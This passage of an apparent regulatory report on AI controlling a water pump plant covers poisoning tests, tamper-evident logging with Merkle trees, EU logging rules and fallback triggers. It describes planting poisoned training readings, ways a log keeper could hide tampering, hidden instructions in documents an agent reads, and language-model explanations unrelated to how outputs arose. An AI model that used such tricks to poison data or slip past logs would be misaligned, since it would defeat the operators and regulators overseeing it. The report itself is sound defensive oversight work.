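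The draft's stated aim is to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Its testing clauses, including one on poisoning resistance, fill about four pages in total, and its clause on acceptance criteria fills less than one. That leaves little room for thresholds for different kinds of AI, so a national regulator should expect to set its own. In the meantime, it can refer to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), a European standard that is already published.

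To test the pump plant's checks for poisoned data, a tester could plant a set of false readings, such as lowered demand on hot mornings, in a copy of the training data. The operator would then run its usual checks without knowing where the false readings are. If the test is repeated with 59 independently designed sets and the checks find every set, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that they would catch at least 95% of similar sets. The tester should also train a model on any false readings that get through and see whether the model still passes the error-rate test.

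The table combines this test with the other requirements for the pump plant. The figures are invented.

| Subject | Number | Yes-or-no check |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | At least 30 days between training and test readings; at most five attempts | No hour of readings appears in both sets |
| Training data | The operator's checks find 59 of 59 planted sets | Every reading has a recorded origin and belongs to a signed version |
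| Vendor | Deletes the data within 30 days of finishing the model | Does not reuse the data without written permission |
| Model file | The plant recalculates the fingerprint every hour | The computer refuses a model without both signatures |
| Inventory | The operator locates every copy of a named version within four hours | A network scan finds no unlisted component |
| Remote access | Each session ends after two hours | Only the operator can open a session |
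| Compromised model | The vendor reports a suspicion within 24 hours; the operator withdraws the AI within five minutes of confirming it | The fallback controller can run without any part of the AI |

Most of these numbers are time limits. Only the poisoning test measures how well a defence works, and none of them gives the probability that an attack will succeed, because attackers change their methods. The yes-or-no checks can be just as strict as the numeric ones if the inspector tests them. For example, the inspector should try to load an unsigned model instead of reading a policy that forbids it.

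### Isolation and retraining

CISA recommends continuously updating models with new plant data. This conflicts with isolating the control network, because each retrained model has to get back into the plant.

A model that never changes gradually falls behind the town. In the small demand forecast from the attack test, a shortage begins when the forecast is 12 cubic metres an hour too low. After the suggested improvements, an attacker could cause an error of 6.5. Suppose new housing makes the forecast fall behind by another 4 each year. The combined error reaches 12 after

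(12 − 6.5) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.4 years.

The pass mark also requires the AI to withstand 1.5 times the attack budget. That raises the attacker's error to 9.75 and shortens the period to just under seven months.

Weekly retraining would keep the forecast more accurate, but it would give an attacker 52 chances a year to introduce a bad version, compared with two for retraining every six months. The newest readings are also the riskiest to learn from, because nobody has had time to notice a frozen sensor or an intruder. The operator could wait 30 days before adding new readings to the training data.

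For this plant, retraining every six months is a sensible compromise. The plant sends its readings out through the one-way link, and the developer trains the new version in the training zone. The signed model then returns through a separate computer that connects to the control network only for the transfer. If each transfer takes an hour, this route is open for two hours a year. Each new version has to pass the tests again before it controls the pumps.

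An AI that uses outside weather forecasts cannot be completely isolated, but the forecast link can be very narrow. A simple program can accept one temperature and one rainfall figure within plausible ranges and discard everything else, which leaves an attacker little room to send in malware.

Other services may need faster updates. On a power grid where many customers are installing solar panels, a forecasting model may be out of date within a month. If testing a new version takes longer than the model stays accurate, the operator should use the AI only for advice and leave control to a system that does not need retraining.

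## Keeping tamper-evident logs

If the low-level switch has to start the pumps, the operator withdraws the pump AI until engineers find out why the water fell so far. The AI may have set the pump speed too low despite correct readings, or the level sensor may have been wrong. Someone may have replaced the model or widened the bounds checker's limits. Or the AI's command may have been fine, but a faulty pump drive failed to carry it out. The reservoir looks the same in every case, so the engineers need a record of what happened.

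The water company and its vendor keep that record, and after an outage both may have a reason to alter it. A tamper-evident log lets someone other than its keeper detect later changes or deletions.

### What to record

The pump AI needs one log entry for each of its 288 daily decisions. The table shows an invented entry.

| Field | Example | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 58,261; 22 July, 07:00:00.2 | The order of events, and whether an entry is missing |
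| Inputs | Level 2.06 m; flow 310 m³ an hour; forecast 31 °C and 0 mm of rain; tariff | Whether the AI had false readings |
| Model version | Hash of the signed model file and its settings | Whether the approved version was running |
| Output | Pump speed 52% | Whether the AI chose an unsafe speed |
| Checker decision | Accepted; limits 30% to 100% | Whether the checker worked, and with which limits |
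| Operator action | None since the last entry; AI in control | Whether a person intervened |
| Plant response | Pumps ran at 55%, as the previous command required | Whether the equipment obeyed |

Each log entry must contain the exact input values the AI received. A data historian may round readings or fill gaps later, so engineers who relied on its values could investigate a decision the AI never made. The computer should also write each entry before it passes on the command, because a command that causes a crash could otherwise go unrecorded. The plant's response goes in the next entry.

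A given version of the pump AI always gives the same command for the same inputs, so engineers can load that version and rerun the 07:00 decision. If they get 75% where the log has 52%, either the log is wrong or a different model was running. This check does not work for most language-model agents, which may answer differently the second time. An agent's log therefore needs the full text of everything it read and wrote, including any document where an attacker could have hidden instructions.

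A log also has to show when something expected did not happen. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators assumed that all was well because their alarms were silent. The draft European standard on AI logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, would cover this case because it defines an "event" to include an expected change that does not occur.

When AI advises an operator, the log needs more detail about the operator's part in the decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from people not exercising oversight properly. At the California grid operator, for example, a log could include what the reviewer of an outage request saw on the screen, how long the screen was open and what the reviewer decided. A reviewer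 who approves a long request after four seconds has probably relied on the AI. Staff may reasonably object to such close monitoring, so the regulator could limit the use of these records to safety investigations.

### EU logging duties

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the text, the duty applies to infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027. Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident, and it lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition.

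Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that this duty covers only logs under the provider's control. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* describes a similar duty for the organisation that uses the system, so the water company would have to keep logs that never leave its plant.

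Six months is too short for the pump plant. A model that someone poisoned to fail on hot mornings might misbehave in July and then not again until the following summer, when the first set of records could already be gone. Six months of logs also say little about the error rate. By the zero-failure rule, half a year without an unsafe command supports a limit of only

3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 unsafe commands a year.

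CEN's draft prEN 18229-1 ties log retention more closely to the possible harm. It defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to tell from the logs whether the approved version of the system was running and whether it was operating within its intended purpose. This definition does not extend to finding the cause of an accident, since an approved model operating within its purpose can still drain a reservoir.

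CEN's draft would require the provider to determine how much traceability the system needs by assessing each hazardous situation against a table of "traceability levels". One criterion is whether the harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it to its source. If a person died in a fire because the hydrants had run dry, the inquiry could take years, and the provider would have to keep the logs that long. The draft counts disruption of infrastructure as harm only if it can injure people or interfere with their fundamental rights, but the loss of a town's water would usually meet that condition.

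The contents list DIN has published for the draft suggests that the rules on storage, retention, log protection and privacy together take up only about a page, so they are unlikely to include a detailed method for detecting tampering.

The European draft refers to a second standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), for much of the technical detail. In this second draft, which reproduces the international one, a log entry can contain a time, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity rating. Triggers for logging include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, model drift and human intervention. Providers must explain and justify the accuracy of their timestamps and specify what happens when the log's memory is full, but the draft sets no limit on clock error. It mentions tamper checks only as something logging "can include".

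VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, summarises the draft's clauses on log content and storage. Under the draft, logs should include failed operations, retries and any switch to a fallback. A "governance scheme" determines who may read, write or delete them. The scheme consists of officially adopted rules, which can come from a regulation, a standard or a guideline, so a national regulator could write them itself. A right to delete makes sense for personal data, but the rules should not let a water company delete records of pump commands.

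Neither standard was finished by autumn 2026. A 12-week ballot on prEN 18229-1 opened on 28 May, according to the Serbian standards body's entry *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (ISS, 2026). ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and DIN now lists that draft. CEN plans to publish the two logging standards on 30 May and 14 June 2027, which would leave providers about six months before Article 12 applies.

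### From hash chains to Merkle trees

Tamper-evident logs use hashes, the same short fingerprints that reveal a changed dataset or model file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a record of any length into a 32-byte value. It is designed to make finding two records with the same hash infeasible. Storing a hash next to each entry offers little protection, because if the log's keeper alters an entry, they can replace its hash too.

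**A hash chain** links the entries. Each new hash covers the current entry together with the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

If someone alters entry 50,000, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of the 55,120 entries that follow it in the year. But a computer that calculates a million hashes a second could recalculate them all in less than a tenth of a second. The alteration is detectable only if someone else holds a later hash from the original chain.

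*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes how to protect existing log entries from an intruder who takes over the computer that keeps the log. The computer seals each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. An intruder who arrives at 2 p.m. finds only the current key and cannot work out earlier keys from it, so they cannot change the morning's entries without detection. They can still write false entries from then on. A dishonest operator who copied the first key could also rewrite the whole log, so the method is less useful to a regulator checking the operator than to an operator guarding against intruders.

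**A Merkle tree** combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. The table shows a tree for eight entries, where H1–2 is the hash of H1 and H2 together.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single entries | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |
| Pairs | H1–2, H3–4, H5–6, H7–8 |
| Groups of four | H1–4, H5–8 |
| Root | H1–8 |

Suppose an inspector already has the root and wants to check that entry 3 is in the log. The keeper supplies the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes H4, H1–2 and H5–8. The inspector hashes entry 3 and combines the result with H4 to get H3–4. Combining that with H1–2 gives H1–4, and combining H1–4 with H5–8 gives a root. If it matches the root the inspector already has, entry 3 is in the log unaltered.

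Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A year's 105,120 entries are more than 2¹⁶ (65,536) but fewer than 2¹⁷ (131,072), so the proof needs at most 17 hashes:

17 × 32 = 544 bytes.

With a hash chain, the inspector would need a hash for every later entry, about 1.7 megabytes on average. Either proof is manageable for one pump plant. The difference matters more for a power grid that records 10,000 measurements a second. After a year, proving a typical entry would take about five terabytes with a chain and 1,248 bytes with a tree.

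Crosby and Wallach (2009) developed this kind of log in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They assumed that the log's keeper may be dishonest and that outside auditors regularly demand proofs. In a log of 80 million events, their prototype could use about three kilobytes of data to prove that an event was present, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

### Consistency proofs and witnesses

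An auditor also needs to know that the keeper has only added to the log since the last check. A consistency proof shows this. Suppose the auditor noted the root after six entries, which combines H1–4 with H5–6. After eight entries, the keeper supplies H1–4, H5–6 and H7–8. The auditor calculates the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. If the keeper has altered entry 2 in the meantime, H1–4 has changed, and no set of hashes will produce both roots. Like an inclusion proof, a consistency proof stays short as the log grows.

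The keeper commits to a version of the log with a signed tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries, the time and the keeper's signature. It sends the tree head to a witness, an outside party that checks each new tree head against the last and stores it. The witness could be the regulator, another utility or a commercial service. The witness needs no access to the plant's network, because the plant can send each tree head and consistency proof, which together total less than a kilobyte, out through its one-way link.

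Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates to vouch for the identity of websites, created false ones for Google and others. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) then described public logs of certificates. These logs use Merkle trees, signed tree heads and both kinds of proof, so a website's owner can look for certificates it never requested. The method works there for far more entries than a waterworks will ever produce. But certificates are public and many people have a reason to check them, whereas nobody will check a pump log unless the regulator pays a witness to do it or does it itself.

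### What a tamper-evident log cannot detect

Like a signed dataset, a valid log can contain false readings, such as those from a frozen level sensor. The remedy is to check the log against a second source that the operator does not control. For example, the electricity company's meter shows roughly how hard the pumps worked in each 15-minute period. If the log records the pumps running at 80% while the meter shows almost no consumption, one of the records is false.

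The operator can also leave an event out before it reaches the log. Missing AI decisions are easy to detect because the decisions follow a fixed schedule. If a day should have 288 entries and the log has 287, one is missing. Operator overrides don't follow a schedule, so the controller that drives the pumps should keep its own count of every command and every change of control, which can be checked against the log. The plant can also have that controller reject any AI command without a valid entry number. This prevents the AI from acting without a log entry, but if logging fails, the AI can no longer control the pumps and the fallback controller has to take over.

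A dishonest keeper could instead maintain two logs, showing one to the regulator and the other to an insurer. Each log would pass every inclusion and consistency proof, so the fraud would be discovered only if somebody compared the tree heads. *Certificate Transparency* left the method of comparison open. For the pump plant, the regulator could require two of three named witnesses to sign a tree head before accepting it. Any two pairs of the three witnesses share at least one member, so the keeper would need a witness willing to sign two conflicting versions.

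The proofs also can't be used to tell an attack from an accident, or to repair the damage. In 2021, a single flipped bit, probably from a hardware fault, left a certificate log called Yeti 2022 inconsistent with its signed tree head. DigiCert, which ran the log, had to stop adding certificates to it. A pump plant should therefore keep a second full copy of its log at another site. If one copy is damaged, the plant can check both against the tree heads to find the genuine one.

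### Limits a regulator can set

The table proposes requirements for the pump plant. The figures are invented, but most of them follow from the plant's other limits.

| Property | Requirement | How an inspector checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | An entry for every AI command that the controller carried out, and for at least 99.9% of all five-minute periods | Compares the log with the controller's own count |
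| Replay | All of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions give the logged command again | Reruns the stored model versions |
| Clock error | At most half a second from universal time | Compares the plant's clocks with a reference clock |
| Outside anchoring | 99% of tree heads reach two witnesses within ten minutes, and none takes more than an hour | Reads the witnesses' times of receipt |
| Retention | Six years for entries and model versions; permanent for tree heads | Requests entries from random dates |
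| Retrieval | One day's entries, with proofs, within an hour; one year's within a day | Makes an unannounced request |

**Completeness** needs the stricter condition for commands because 99.9% alone would allow 105 missing entries a year. The AI may issue only one unsafe command a year, and it could be among those 105. Missing entries are unlikely to be random, because a computer too overloaded to write its log may also be late with its readings. The regulator could count every unlogged command as unsafe until the operator shows from other records that it was not. The looser 99.9% requirement then applies when the fallback controller is running the pumps and the log is needed only to confirm which controller is active.

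When investigators combine records from different devices, clock errors can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose an operator's override and a low pump command are recorded one second apart. Their order is reliable only if each clock is accurate to within half a second. The task force on the 2003 blackout spent much of its effort putting thousands of records in order, and recommended wider use of synchronised recorders. Power grids need much more accurate clocks than waterworks because faults spread through a grid within fractions of a second. PRC-002, a NERC standard for recording grid disturbances, requires clocks to be within two milliseconds of universal time.

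**Outside anchoring** means sending a tree head to the witnesses. Until it reaches them, the keeper can rewrite the newest entries without leaving a trace. A full reservoir lasts six hours with the pumps stopped, so the commands that drained it may be spread over as many as 72 entries. If the plant sent one tree head a day, the operator could rewrite the record of the entire episode after the switch acted. With a one-hour limit, at most the last 12 or so entries can be changed, and usually only two or three. Sending a tree head every five minutes uses only about 100 megabytes of data a year. The times at which witnesses receive the tree heads also make it harder to backdate an entry, though they are too coarse to replace a clock check.

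**Retention** for six years covers the five-year uptime assessment and leaves a year for an inquiry. The operator also has to keep the model versions, since engineers cannot replay a decision without the model that made it. **Retrieval** should be quick because other towns may be using the same vendor's model. If the AI misread a sensor in one town, the others need to know before their own morning peak. An operator that takes three weeks to extract the records may be of little help to them, even if it meets every other requirement in the table.

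### Storage and confidentiality

CEN's draft of the international standard warns that logging adds overhead and can slow an AI system down. For the pump AI, this overhead is negligible. Even at one kilobyte per entry, a generous estimate, a year's log takes up 105 megabytes, and six years of logs would fit on a cheap memory stick.

An AI that inspects one camera image of one megabyte every second takes in about 32 terabytes a year. The operator could log a hash of every image but delete most of the images after 30 days, keeping only those from around an alarm or a change of control. A hash can later prove that a surviving image has not been altered since it was logged, but nobody can reconstruct a deleted image from its hash. The regulator should approve the rule for which images to keep, because investigators may need images of an event that raised no alarm.

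Plant logs are as sensitive as the training data, and they also show how the AI responds to each input. If every plant sent the regulator a full copy of its log, Merkle trees would be unnecessary. For a single plant, this would be simpler and take only slightly more resources, but collecting logs from 500 waterworks would create the kind of central store that CISA warns about.

Witnesses need only the tree heads, which contain no readings. But an inspector who asks for one entry also receives the hash of a neighbouring entry as part of the proof, and could recover a short entry from its hash by trying every possible combination of values. If each of the five inputs had 20 possible values and the pump speed had 101, there would be about 323 million combinations, which a computer could try in about half a minute at ten million a second. The plant can prevent this by adding a long random number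 to each entry before hashing it, and disclosing that number only with the entry.

The same approach helps with personal data. The operator can replace employees' names with codes and store the list of names separately. When the law requires the names to be deleted, the operator deletes the list, and the hashes remain valid.

### Recording a decision and explaining it

A complete log shows that the AI read 31 °C and chose a speed of 52%, but not why that temperature led to that speed. CISA says the difficulty of explaining AI decisions is an obstacle to auditing AI and correcting its errors, and that a robust audit trail of those decisions may be hard to produce even where regulations require one.

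Replaying a logged forecast with corrected inputs can explain part of its error. Suppose the small demand forecast from the attack test was 12 cubic metres an hour too low one morning, and the town was 4 °C warmer than the weather service predicted. Engineers can rerun the forecast with the true temperature. Each degree adds 2 cubic metres an hour, so the result rises by 8, and the bad weather forecast accounts for two thirds of the error. They can then look for the cause of the rest in the other inputs or in the model.

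The effects of individual inputs are harder to separate in a neural network, because correcting two inputs together may change the output by more or less than the sum of the changes from correcting each one alone. Replay also does not show why training made the model respond as it does. Engineers have to examine the dataset used to train that version to find out.

A language model can explain its output, but the reason it gives may be plausible and have little to do with how it produced that output. An inspector can measure whether a replayed decision matches the log but has no comparable test of whether an explanation is true. The rule should therefore require the replay and treat any written explanation only as a lead for the engineers to check.

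## What must happen when a limit is breached

If the pump AI misses a decision, the plant's own equipment has to respond within minutes, and to some faults within seconds. If the AI has issued three unsafe commands in a year, the regulator has to decide whether it may keep running the pumps. That decision takes days because engineers first have to read the logs and rerun the AI's decisions. Most triggers, the measured conditions that set off a prescribed response, therefore need both an automatic response and a regulatory one. The regulator would act too slowly to stop a reservoir from draining, but its review is still needed because software in the plant cannot judge whether the vendor has corrected a fault properly.

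CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which a plant goes back to a non-AI system, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet safety requirements. It does not specify numeric values for these thresholds.

### Why "off" is seldom the safe condition

The fail-safe response is the prescribed action that keeps the service in a safe condition after a trigger. It is usually another way of providing the service because, as at the pump plant, switching off an essential service rarely makes it safe.

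On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan shut down both the main and backup programs that process flight plans for UK air traffic controllers, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The software was conventional, not AI. NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control, uses it to extract the British part of each flight plan for its controllers. At 8:32 the main program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, which share the code DVL, and the program confused them. It calculated that the flight would leave British airspace before entering it, treated the plan as corrupt and disconnected itself to keep false data from reaching the controllers. The backup took over, read the same plan and also disconnected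 itself. Both had shut down within about 20 seconds.

Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 at busy times. The controllers' system held data covering the next four hours, but flights change speed and route, and NATS estimates that staff can keep up with the changes for only about two hours. Flight restrictions began at 11:00 with a limit of 360 flights an hour, which fell to 30 by 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

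Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, so shutting down did protect the aircraft. But most of the flights could wait on the ground, whereas a town would still need drinking water during a nine-hour shutdown. NATS defends the shutdown because the program could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. That is a fair argument for stopping the first program but a poor one for giving the same plan to the second. The manufacturer agreed with hindsight that the design should have prevented the plan from reaching the second program.

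### Simplex and run-time assurance

The best-known design for a safe handover is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the equipment most of the time, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module, which must also be simple enough to verify, selects which one is in control. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the result as a system with the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

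*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this fallback with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but verified. Checking whether a list is in order is easy, so the system runs the fast program first and uses the slow one if the result is wrong or late. The final list is always correct as long as the fast program can only rearrange the items, not change them.

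A pump speed is harder to check than a sorted list, because whether 52% is safe depends on how much water the town uses next. Simplex therefore checks the condition that a command would put the plant in. A condition is recoverable if the simple controller can start from it and keep the plant safe from then on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test in which the decision module calculates what could happen if the complex controller ran the plant for one more interval and the simple controller ran it afterwards. If that could end in harm, the simple controller takes over immediately. This keeps the plant safe whatever the complex controller commands, provided the calculation covers the worst command it could give.

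Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised, and a second controller uses the older, simpler control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can handle.

This approach is called run-time assurance. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, applies it to aircraft functions that are too complex to verify in the usual way. When a monitor detects that a safety limit is about to be breached, a switch passes control to a trusted backup. The backup can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a collision-avoidance system whose backup is one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull.

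*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe, which is useful when the backup is complicated. The pump plant's backup is an ordinary level controller, so a regulator can ask for the advance proof instead.

### The latest moment to hand over the pumps

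For the pump plant, the recoverable conditions depend mainly on the water level and the outflow to the town. Suppose a full reservoir is 3 metres deep and holds 1,440 cubic metres, which is six hours' supply at an average use of 240 cubic metres an hour. Each metre of depth then holds 480 cubic metres. The low-level switch acts at 0.50 metres. On a busy morning the town uses 360 cubic metres an hour, and the pumps can deliver at most 400. If the pumps stopped, the water would fall by

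360 ÷ 480 = 0.75 metres an hour, or 1.25 centimetres a minute.

The plant checks the level every five minutes. The fallback controller can take charge immediately, but pumps that have stopped need another 15 minutes to build up speed without sending a pressure surge through the pipes. The water can fall 25 centimetres in those 20 minutes. The level reading may also be 10 centimetres too high, the largest error in the attack budget. The AI therefore has to give up control when the reading falls to

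0.50 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.85 metres.

According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), engineers commonly set the switching point by shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest possible change and the length of one time step.

At a reading of 2.00 metres, the plant has a margin of 1.15 metres. With the pumps stopped, that lasts about 92 minutes on a busy morning, but more than four and a half hours at night, when the town uses 120 cubic metres an hour. Using the measured outflow to set a lower handover level at night would gain only 17 centimetres, and the plant would then depend on a flow meter whose readings an attacker can falsify. A burst main could also increase the outflow during the night.

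The fallback can hold the level only if the pumps can deliver more than the town uses. If a heatwave raised use to 440 cubic metres an hour for two hours, the water would fall another 17 centimetres even with the pumps at full speed, so the handover level would have to rise by at least that much. If the shortfall lasted for days, no handover level would be safe, and the town would need bigger pumps.

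The level rule should read the fallback's own sensor, so that one frozen reading cannot both mislead the AI and disable the rule. The regulator should not use the rule as a reason to allow the AI a greater number of unsafe commands until the operator has shown that the rule and the AI are independent.

### Triggers, responses and conditions for return

The table gives rules for the pump plant, with invented figures. The level rule above always applies and overrides any waiting period in the table.

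| Trigger | Automatic response | Regulatory response | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or missing decision | The pumps keep their last speed; the fallback takes over after two misses in a row | None, unless the plant has more than 150 handovers in a year | Six valid, punctual decisions in a row; the AI then returns automatically |
| Repeated unsafe commands (four rejections in 24 hours, or one action of the low-level switch) | The fallback takes over and the AI stays out | The operator reports within three days; a third confirmed episode in 12 months suspends the approval | Engineers have found the cause, and any corrected version has passed the error-rate and attack tests |
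| Newly found attack | None, because the plant cannot detect it; the operator hands over within a day | The regulator warns every operator of the same model within a day | The AI passes the attack test with the new attack included |
| Suspected data corruption | The fallback takes over before the next decision | The operator and vendor report within 24 hours | The readings agree again; if training data is suspect, a new model trained on clean data has passed both tests |
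| Broken log | The plant stores entries temporarily; the fallback takes over after one hour | The operator reports the gap within three days | The log is complete and two witnesses have confirmed it |

One missed decision is nearly harmless, since the water falls only about 6 centimetres in five minutes even if the pumps stop. Handing over control after every miss would cause more disturbance than the miss itself. Keeping the pumps at their last speed is a crude version of the stored safe plans that *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions for controllers whose safety check runs out of time. It works only for minutes. The regulatory response is light because a fine for each miss would encourage the operator to accept decisions that arrive later.

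The AI returns 30 minutes after a single rejection by the bounds checker, since one rejection is usually a false alarm. Four rejections within 24 hours are a good reason to call an engineer. If the plant has 105 false rejections a year at random times, three will fall within 24 hours about every three or four months, but four will do so only about once in three years. A single action by the low-level switch is also reason enough to call an engineer, because that switch should act far less often.

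The regulator should count only episodes that engineers have confirmed as unsafe. An AI that averages one such episode a year, exactly the limit, would have at least two in 26% of years and at least three in 8%. Suspending approval after the second episode in a year would therefore remove many systems that meet the limit.

Unlike most breaches, a newly found attack will probably be reported by a laboratory or a researcher while everything at the plant looks normal. The one-day limit for a compromised model should apply here too, because an attacker could use the weakness every day. The regulator has to act just as quickly, because thirty towns may run the same vendor's model and the first to hear may not tell the others. The warning should name the inputs at risk without explaining how to carry out the attack.

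The plant should act as soon as data corruption is suspected, for example when a model file has the wrong fingerprint or a water balance does not add up. Waiting for proof could leave the town without water, whereas a false alarm only wastes a little electricity. If the level reading itself may be corrupted, the fallback needs to use its separate sensor.

The response to a broken log is the most debatable. A missing record does not make the next command more dangerous, so it does not justify stopping the pumps and interrupting the water supply. But the AI cannot run unrecorded for long, because nobody could count its unsafe commands, and an intruder might well disable the log first. An immediate handover would be safe, but it would happen whenever the link to the witnesses dropped for a minute. The one-hour grace period matches the longest delay that the logging rules allow. During that hour,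 the plant still numbers every entry and keeps it in a temporary store. If that store also fails, the pump controller rejects the unnumbered commands and the fallback takes over immediately.

An AI that disengages for a minor reason can resume by itself, but someone has to lift a suspended approval. In January 2026, California's Public Utilities Commission asked companies whether its staff should be able to reinstate some suspended driverless taxi permits once the operator shows how it solved the problem. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) answered that they should, and that only unusual cases should go to the commissioners. Quick decisions by a regulator's staff also suit a waterworks, as long as the evidence includes a test and not just the operator's explanation.

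### When many systems hand over at once

A response that works at one site can fail when hundreds of sites need it in the same hour. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes stop and ask a remote worker for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

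In its filing to the commission, Waymo reports that requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Answers slowed, and some of the waiting cars stood still at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

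Waymo had about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A San Francisco emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders. A state law due to take effect in July 2026 requires an answer within 30 seconds. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

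Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Each request for help was reasonable on its own. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, the underlying weakness is an approach that treats each car as independent and not as part of a larger system. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out.

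Waterworks could have the same problem. Suppose 300 plants use the same weather service and it fails. Every AI hands over to a fallback controller within minutes, and every town keeps its water. But the fallback controllers ignore electricity tariffs, and if each plant's pumps draw 200 kilowatts more than they did under the AI, the grid has to supply another 60 megawatts. If an engineer then has to spend 20 minutes checking each plant before its AI resumes control, a vendor with five engineers needs 20 hours to check them all.

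A regulator should therefore ask vendors how many sites they can support at once, and test the answer by simulating the failure of a shared service. Handovers that aren't urgent can also be spread out. A plant can run safely for an hour on its last weather forecast, so each plant could wait a random time within that hour before handing over, and do the same before returning to the AI.

### Switching back and forth

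If the AI handed control to the fallback at 0.85 metres and regained it at 0.86, the plant could switch repeatedly between controllers, which engineers call chattering. Each change of speed wears the pumps and disturbs the pressure in the pipes. The usual solution is to set the return level well above the handover level. If the return level is 1.50 metres, the fallback needs about two hours of full pumping at average use to reach it. A minimum of 30 minutes on the fallback prevents chattering from other causes. After a fourth handover in a day, the AI should not regain control until someone has checked it.

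Repeated switching can also hide the cause of a fault, as it did at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Its bot detection system uses a machine learning model that judges requests by a list of traits, called features. A program produces a new list every five minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions on 18 November 2025 more than doubled the length of some lists. The software that routes customers' traffic had a limit of 200 features so that it could reserve memory in advance. This was far above the 60 or so in use, but the long list exceeded it, the software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

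The failures began at about 11:20 UTC. At first only part of the database had the change, so good and bad lists alternated. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers suspected an attack. They had installed a good list by 14:30, and all services were back to normal at 17:06.

The limit was sensible, but crashing was a bad response to a breach. The software could have rejected the long list and kept the previous one, much as the engineers eventually did by hand. An older version of the software did not crash, but it gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. At the pump plant, the system should likewise reject a faulty settings file and keep the last approved one, and it should never give the AI a zero in place of a missing reading.

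During recovery, a backlog of login attempts slowed Cloudflare's customer dashboard again between 14:40 and 15:30, which is another reason to bring systems back in stages.

### Attackers who force the fallback

An attacker who can't make the AI issue an unsafe command may still be able to trigger its removal by sending false readings that upset the water balance or by cutting the link to the weather service. More sensitive triggers make this easier.

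An attacker who forces the pump plant onto its fallback gains little, because the town keeps its water and only the electricity bill rises. That holds only if the fallback can run the plant for weeks and is as well protected as the AI. If the operator secured the AI but left the old level controller with a default password, an attacker would want the fallback to take over. The fallback's computer therefore needs the same security level as the AI, and the attack test should cover it too.

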